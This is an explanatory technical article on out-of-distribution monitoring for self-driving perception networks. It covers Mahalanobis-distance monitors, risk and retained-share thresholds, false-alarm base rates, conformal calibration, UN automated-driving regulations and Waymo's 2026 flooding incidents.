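Their defence is stronger for Lost and Found than for Fishyscapes. All twelve kinds of object pasted into Fishyscapes Static have a COCO category, so a network trained on COCO outliers may have learned to give uncertain predictions for cows and sofas in particular. Shoeb and colleagues leave Fishyscapes Static out of their comparison because its pasted objects resemble this kind of training data.

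For a developer, prior exposure to outliers is acceptable if it helps the detector find more real obstacles. On RoadObstacle21, outlier training raises RbA's AUPRC from 87.9 to 95.1 and lowers its FPR95 from 3.33% to 0.08%. However, Shoeb and colleagues found that it also lowers mIoU on the known classes, by 2.5 points for RbA and 1.6 for the entropy method. It is still unclear how well such a detector handles objects unlike any of the outliers it was trained on. Researchers could measure this by removing one group from the outliers, such as all animals, and testing on that group, but Shoeb and colleagues found little work on how the choice of outliers affects the results.

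## Setting the limit between accepted and rejected input

A detector such as RbA gives each pixel a score, and someone has to choose the score at which the vehicle stops relying on the perception model. One way to choose it is to start from the accuracy the model has to reach. Under this approach, a dataset counts as in-distribution for a model if the model reaches that accuracy on it after a monitor has rejected the doubtful pixels. The same dataset can therefore be in-distribution for one model and out-of-distribution for another.

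### Distance from a class's usual output

Henriksson and colleagues built such a monitor from the 19 output values that a Cityscapes network computes for each pixel. They ran the network on the training images and collected the output vectors of correctly labelled pixels, up to a million per class and at most 10,000 per class from any one image. These gave them a mean vector μ_c and a covariance matrix S_c for each class c. A new pixel with output vector o and predicted class c has the Mahalanobis distance

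MD_c(o) = √((o − μ_c)ᵀ S_c⁻¹ (o − μ_c)).

Because it uses the covariance matrix, the Mahalanobis distance is larger for unusual deviations than for common ones of the same size. Suppose that, for pixels correctly labelled "car", the outputs for truck and bus each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.8, so they mostly rise and fall together. A pixel with both outputs one unit above their means has a Mahalanobis distance of 1.05. A pixel with truck one unit above and bus one unit below has the same Euclidean distance from the mean, but its Mahalanobis distance is 3.16.

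Softmax outputs, which the paper's algorithm uses, always add up to one, so S_c has no inverse and the software must use a substitute, such as a pseudo-inverse.

A larger problem is that the distance, like softmax and entropy scores, depends only on the network's output, so it stays small when the network confidently labels a crate as road. Dario and colleagues would class this as a monitor of the model's scope rather than an OOD monitor, because an unusual output can come from an unusual image or from the network misreading an ordinary one. They would judge it by whether it catches errors, which is how Henriksson and colleagues test it.

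### Risk against retained share

Henriksson and colleagues define risk as 1 − IoU, computed over the accepted pixels only. The retained share is the number of accepted pixels divided by the number of labelled ones. To get a curve of one against the other, they

1. run the network on a labelled image and compute each pixel's distance from its predicted class,
2. accept the pixels whose distance is below a threshold ε,
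3. compute the risk and the retained share for the accepted pixels,
4. repeat this for 60 thresholds between the smallest and largest distance in the image, and average the results over the dataset at each step.

Rejecting pixels lowers the risk only if the monitor rejects mostly wrong ones. In the earlier example of a person with 80 true positives, 10 false positives and 30 false negatives, the risk is 33%. If the monitor rejects 25 pixels, of which 5 are true positives, 5 false positives and 15 false negatives, the IoU becomes 75/95 and the risk falls to 21%. If all 25 are true positives, the IoU becomes 55/95 and the risk rises to 42%. In practice, one network's risk rose on several of the test sets as the threshold became stricter, which Henriksson and colleagues read as a sign of overfitting.

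As an example, they require a risk of at most 15% and a retained share of at least 50%. A dataset is in-distribution for a network if some threshold meets both requirements.

### Three networks on unfamiliar streets

The three networks were PSPNet and two versions of DeepLabv3+, one with a MobileNetV2 encoder and one with the larger ResNet-101. All three were trained only on Cityscapes labels. The test images came from Cityscapes, KITTI-360 (Karlsruhe), A2D2 (south-east Germany) and BDD100K, which Henriksson and colleagues divided by GPS position into 3,281 American and 362 Israeli images. The table gives the percentage mIoU without rejection and the percentage retained when rejection lowers the risk to 15%.

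| Test images | PSPNet mIoU | MobileNet mIoU | ResNet mIoU | PSPNet retained | MobileNet retained | ResNet retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes validation | 82.48 | 80.05 | 80.95 | 99.19 | 98.18 | 98.67 |
| KITTI-360 training | 74.41 | 71.66 | 76.10 | 94.59 | 62.22 | 98.31 |
| KITTI-360 validation | 72.81 | 70.92 | 74.73 | 86.19 | 46.36 | 93.48 |
| A2D2 | 59.38 | 52.82 | 68.77 | 0.27 | 0.01 | 42.66 |
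| BDD100K, United States | 46.86 | 47.57 | 57.45 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.61 |
| BDD100K, Israel | 45.07 | 42.01 | 57.31 | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.07 |

All three networks pass on Cityscapes and fail on A2D2 and BDD100K. On the KITTI-360 validation images, PSPNet and the ResNet network pass but the MobileNet network fails, so the same streets are in-distribution for two networks and out-of-distribution for the third. Cityscapes scores are also a poor basis for choosing a network, because PSPNet scores highest of the three on Cityscapes but 10.6 points below the ResNet network on the American images in BDD100K.

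The values are near zero because the networks make more errors on BDD100K and the distance is also worse at detecting them. Its AUROC for distinguishing correct from incorrect pixel predictions is 0.88 to 0.89 on the Cityscapes validation images, 0.72 to 0.80 on KITTI-360, and 0.54 to 0.73 on BDD100K.

### How firm the verdicts are

The most serious weakness is how the thresholds are set. The 60 steps run from each image's own smallest distance to its largest, so the same step is a different threshold in every image. If distances run from 1 to 10 in one image and from 5 to 50 in another, the halfway step is 5.5 in the first and 27.5 in the second. A vehicle can't determine in advance which step suits an image. Henriksson and colleagues say the procedure is infeasible online and present the results as the best the method could do. A single fixed threshold would probably retain less at the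 same risk, so the reported passes are less reliable than the reported failures.

The datasets also differ in labelling and camera direction. KITTI-360 follows the Cityscapes labelling style, but A2D2 divides some broad classes more finely, and some BDD100K cameras don't face straight ahead. A2D2's failure may therefore be partly due to differences in how things such as cobblestones are labelled. In the two BDD100K rows, the best network scores almost the same in the United States and Israel, so country seems to have mattered little for it. The other two networks were less accurate in Israel, the MobileNet network by 5.6 points.

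Henriksson and colleagues chose the limits of 15% permitted risk and 50% retained share for illustration. The ResNet network fails on A2D2 with a retained share of 42.66%, but would pass if the permitted risk were 15.24%. The MobileNet network passes on one part of KITTI-360 and fails on the other, although its mIoU differs by less than a point between them and neither part was in its training data. The retained share also doesn't show which pixels were kept. People usually cover a small part of a street image, so a monitor could reject every pedestrian and still keep most of the pixels. For a real vehicle, a requirement for each safety-relevant class would make more sense than one average.

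Judging a whole dataset at once is coarse. BDD100K might fail because some of its camera angles are unusual, even though most of its other images would pass. Henriksson and colleagues recommend working through the ODD one part at a time. For each weak part, developers add training data or use the monitor to reject the input, and they restrict the ODD if neither is enough.

### Alarms per hour

Like a monitor that looks for the few pixels of a lost crate, a monitor for whole frames checks almost entirely ordinary input, so even a small error rate produces many false alarms. At 10 frames a second, a vehicle records 36,000 frames an hour. If the monitor accepts 95% of ordinary frames, the usual setting in research papers, it flags 1,800 frames in an hour of entirely ordinary driving.

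Now suppose 1% of frames are OOD and the monitor catches 84% of them, as the best feature-density monitor in Keser and colleagues' tests did with images of lost cargo. Of the 360 OOD frames in an hour it flags 302, and of the 35,640 ordinary ones it flags 1,782. Only 302 of 2,084 alarms are right, or about one in seven. In general, the share of correct alarms is

πt / (πt + (1 − π)f),

where π is the share of OOD frames, t the share of those that the monitor catches, and f the share of ordinary frames it flags. The table keeps t at 84% and varies the other two.

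| OOD frames | 5% of ordinary frames flagged | 1% flagged | 0.1% flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | 90% | 99% |
| 1% | 15% | 46% | 89% |
| 0.1% | 1.7% | 7.8% | 46% |

The right-hand columns are optimistic because a stricter limit on false alarms requires a threshold that also accepts more OOD frames, so t would fall below 84%. Nobody knows π for a real service. It changes with the route and the weather, so the same monitor's alarms could be mostly correct in a storm and almost always false on a clear day.

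Combining checks raises the false-alarm rate further. Dario and colleagues' runway system includes a simple OOD monitor that measures an image's brightness, saturation, entropy and number of edges, and flags the image if any of the four is outside its usual range. If each range leaves out 1% of ordinary images and the four vary independently, the monitor flags 1 − 0.99⁴, or 3.9%, of them. At 10 frames a second, that would be about 1,400 frames an hour, not counting any rejected by the system's other two monitors.

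### Smoothing over time

A vehicle doesn't have to react to a single frame. One option is a running average,

s̄ₜ = (1 − a) s̄ₜ₋₁ + a sₜ,

where sₜ is the score of the current frame and a sets how quickly the average follows it. With a = 0.2, the average has moved 67% of the way to a new level after five frames and 89% after ten. Another option is to count flagged frames and raise an alarm when, say, five of the last ten are flagged.

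If frames were independent, the counting rule would work very well. With a 5% chance of a false flag per frame, five or more of ten frames would be falsely flagged about 0.006% of the time, or roughly twice in an hour's 36,000 windows. With an 84% chance of catching each OOD frame, the rule would catch 99.8% of ten-frame windows that are entirely OOD.

Consecutive frames aren't independent, though, so the real improvement will be much smaller. If an unusual tunnel wall causes a false flag in one frame, it will probably do so in the next nine. If the monitor misses a grey pallet on grey asphalt, it may miss it in every frame until the car reaches it. Smoothing removes flicker from borderline scores but not errors that persist. It also delays the alarm by about half a second, and an object visible in only three frames never triggers the rule.

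### Conformal calibration

Christensen and colleagues set the threshold for their kernel boundary by ranking the scores of held-out recordings. This method, called conformal calibration, limits false alarms without assuming a particular shape for the score distribution. For a monitor that scores whole frames, a developer takes n ordinary frames not used in training and chooses a tolerated false-alarm rate α. The threshold is the k-th lowest in-distribution score among these frames, where k is α(n + 1) rounded down. With 500 frames and α = 5%, k is 25.

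The limit holds only if the old and new frames are *exchangeable*, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, but frames from a calibration drive in June and a journey in November are not, because the light differs enough to tell which frame is new. The monitor may then flag far more than 5% of frames that the developers would consider ordinary.

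Frames from the same drive resemble each other, so video breaks the assumption even within one season, and treating each drive as one unit is safer. The developer sets the threshold at the lowest score found in any of 19 similar drives. A new drive from the same source then has at most a 5% chance of raising any false alarm. This method can't guarantee 5% with fewer than 19 drives, and even with 19 the threshold may be so low that the monitor misses many inputs it should reject.

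The guarantee also holds only on average over all ordinary frames. If a tenth of them were taken at night, the monitor could flag half of the night frames and none of the others and still have a false-alarm rate of 5%. Calibrating day and night separately solves this, but someone has to identify the distinction first.

Developers could calibrate a limit on risk in a similar way, using labelled images. Henriksson and colleagues' results show why such a limit might not work on a different dataset. Reducing the risk to 15% requires rejecting less than 2% of pixels on Cityscapes, but more than 99% on BDD100K.

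### What the vehicle does after an alarm

Rejecting a prediction leaves the planner with an unlabelled patch of image that may still contain a pedestrian. Henriksson and colleagues conclude that the vehicle should "proceed with caution". It could slow down, leave more room, or treat the unlabelled patch as an obstacle until another sensor shows otherwise. A stronger response is to hand control to a human driver, if there is one. The strongest is a minimal-risk manoeuvre, in which the vehicle brings itself to a safer state, usually a stop.

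Hodge and colleagues want developers to decide before deployment how to respond to each alert, including the immediate action, how to assess the alert's impact, and how to correct its cause. The threshold depends on that response. When one alarm in seven is right, a response is worthwhile only if its benefit in the one real case outweighs its combined harm in the six false ones. Easing off the accelerator could meet that condition, but stopping in a motorway lane almost certainly couldn't, so stopping needs a stricter threshold or confirmation from another source.

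Dario and colleagues measure this trade-off by the safety gained through the monitor, the hazard that remains despite it, and the loss of availability. A monitor that rejects every input scores perfectly on the first two, but the car is never available. AUROC incorporates none of these three measures.

### What UN rules require at the boundary

The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane keeping at up to 130 km/h. It applies to roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists, with a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic, so most Cityscapes streets are outside its scope. The system must first adapt its speed to conditions such as bad weather, and its maximum speed depends on what the sensors can do in those conditions. It must issue a *transition demand*, a request that the driver take over, in situations such as bad weather, missing lane markings, roadworks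 or a load falling from a lorry. If the driver doesn't respond, the system must carry out a minimum risk manoeuvre.

California temporarily barred the robotaxi company Waymo from freeways in November 2026 after several incidents, according to ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026). In one incident, similar to the roadworks example, three driverless cars entered an active construction zone.

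Under Regulation No. 157, the system must continuously check for failures and check how far its sensors can detect a target. It could pass both checks while facing an unfamiliar object in clear air. After the alarm, the system must keep minimising risk to other road users during the manoeuvre. It normally may not start a lane change in the first three seconds, during which a car at 100 km/h travels 83 metres. If unreliable camera images caused the alarm, the vehicle still has to use those images or its other sensors to guide itself to a stop.

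The rules that a UN forum adopted in June 2026 go beyond lane keeping. They consist of UN Regulation No. 185, for countries that approve vehicle types before sale, and the parallel Global Technical Regulation No. 26. They take effect in January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). According to Xinhua's *UN official hails 1st global driverless vehicle rules, praises China's role* (2026), manufacturers must have audited safety processes, run credible tests, provide structured evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk, and monitor and report its performance in service. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a summary of the proposed technical regulation, adds that the evidence must include a safety case showing that the system can safely perform the entire driving task.

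A draft amendment listed by GlobalAutoRegs changes one table's term for the response at the boundary from "minimal risk manoeuvre" to "fallback to a mitigated risk condition". The new wording emphasises the state the vehicle reaches rather than a single manoeuvre. A manufacturer that excludes heavy rain from its ODD would presumably have to explain in the safety case how the vehicle recognises heavy rain and then reaches such a condition. The choice of threshold would therefore be part of the evidence. The details may still change, since GlobalAutoRegs lists plans for a second phase of work from 2026 to 2028.

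### Waymo and flooded roads

In 2026, Waymo repeatedly restricted its service because of flooding. The first case began on 20 April, when an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo submitted to NHTSA, the US road safety agency, states that the car detected water it might not be able to cross but drove on at reduced speed. Detection had worked, so a lower alarm threshold would not have helped. The defect was that on faster roads the system might slow down for such water without stopping.

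That same day Waymo narrowed what it calls the approved scope of operation, using weather-related controls and map changes to exclude times and places with a higher risk of flooding on fast roads. It later recalled all 3,791 affected vehicles and began work on a final remedy. Despite the interim limits, another empty car drove into a flooded road and got stuck during storms in Atlanta on 20 May. TTNews' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk* reports that Waymo said the next day it had halted service in Atlanta, Austin, Dallas and Houston; San Antonio was already paused.

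A stop that is safe for one car can block the street for everyone else, including the emergency services. Campbell (2026) reports in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* that on 18 November, several robotaxis in the city couldn't get through flooded streets and held up traffic before Waymo suspended the service.

Five days later, Waymo paused its Bay Area service before the water arrived, starting at 4 a.m. on 23 November, because of forecasts of severe storms and exceptionally high tides. A limit based on forecasts needs no camera image and leaves time to get the cars off the road, but it also cancels rides on streets that stay dry. ABC News reports that city officials had also asked residents to avoid nonessential travel, so the city didn't consider the conditions sensible for human drivers either.
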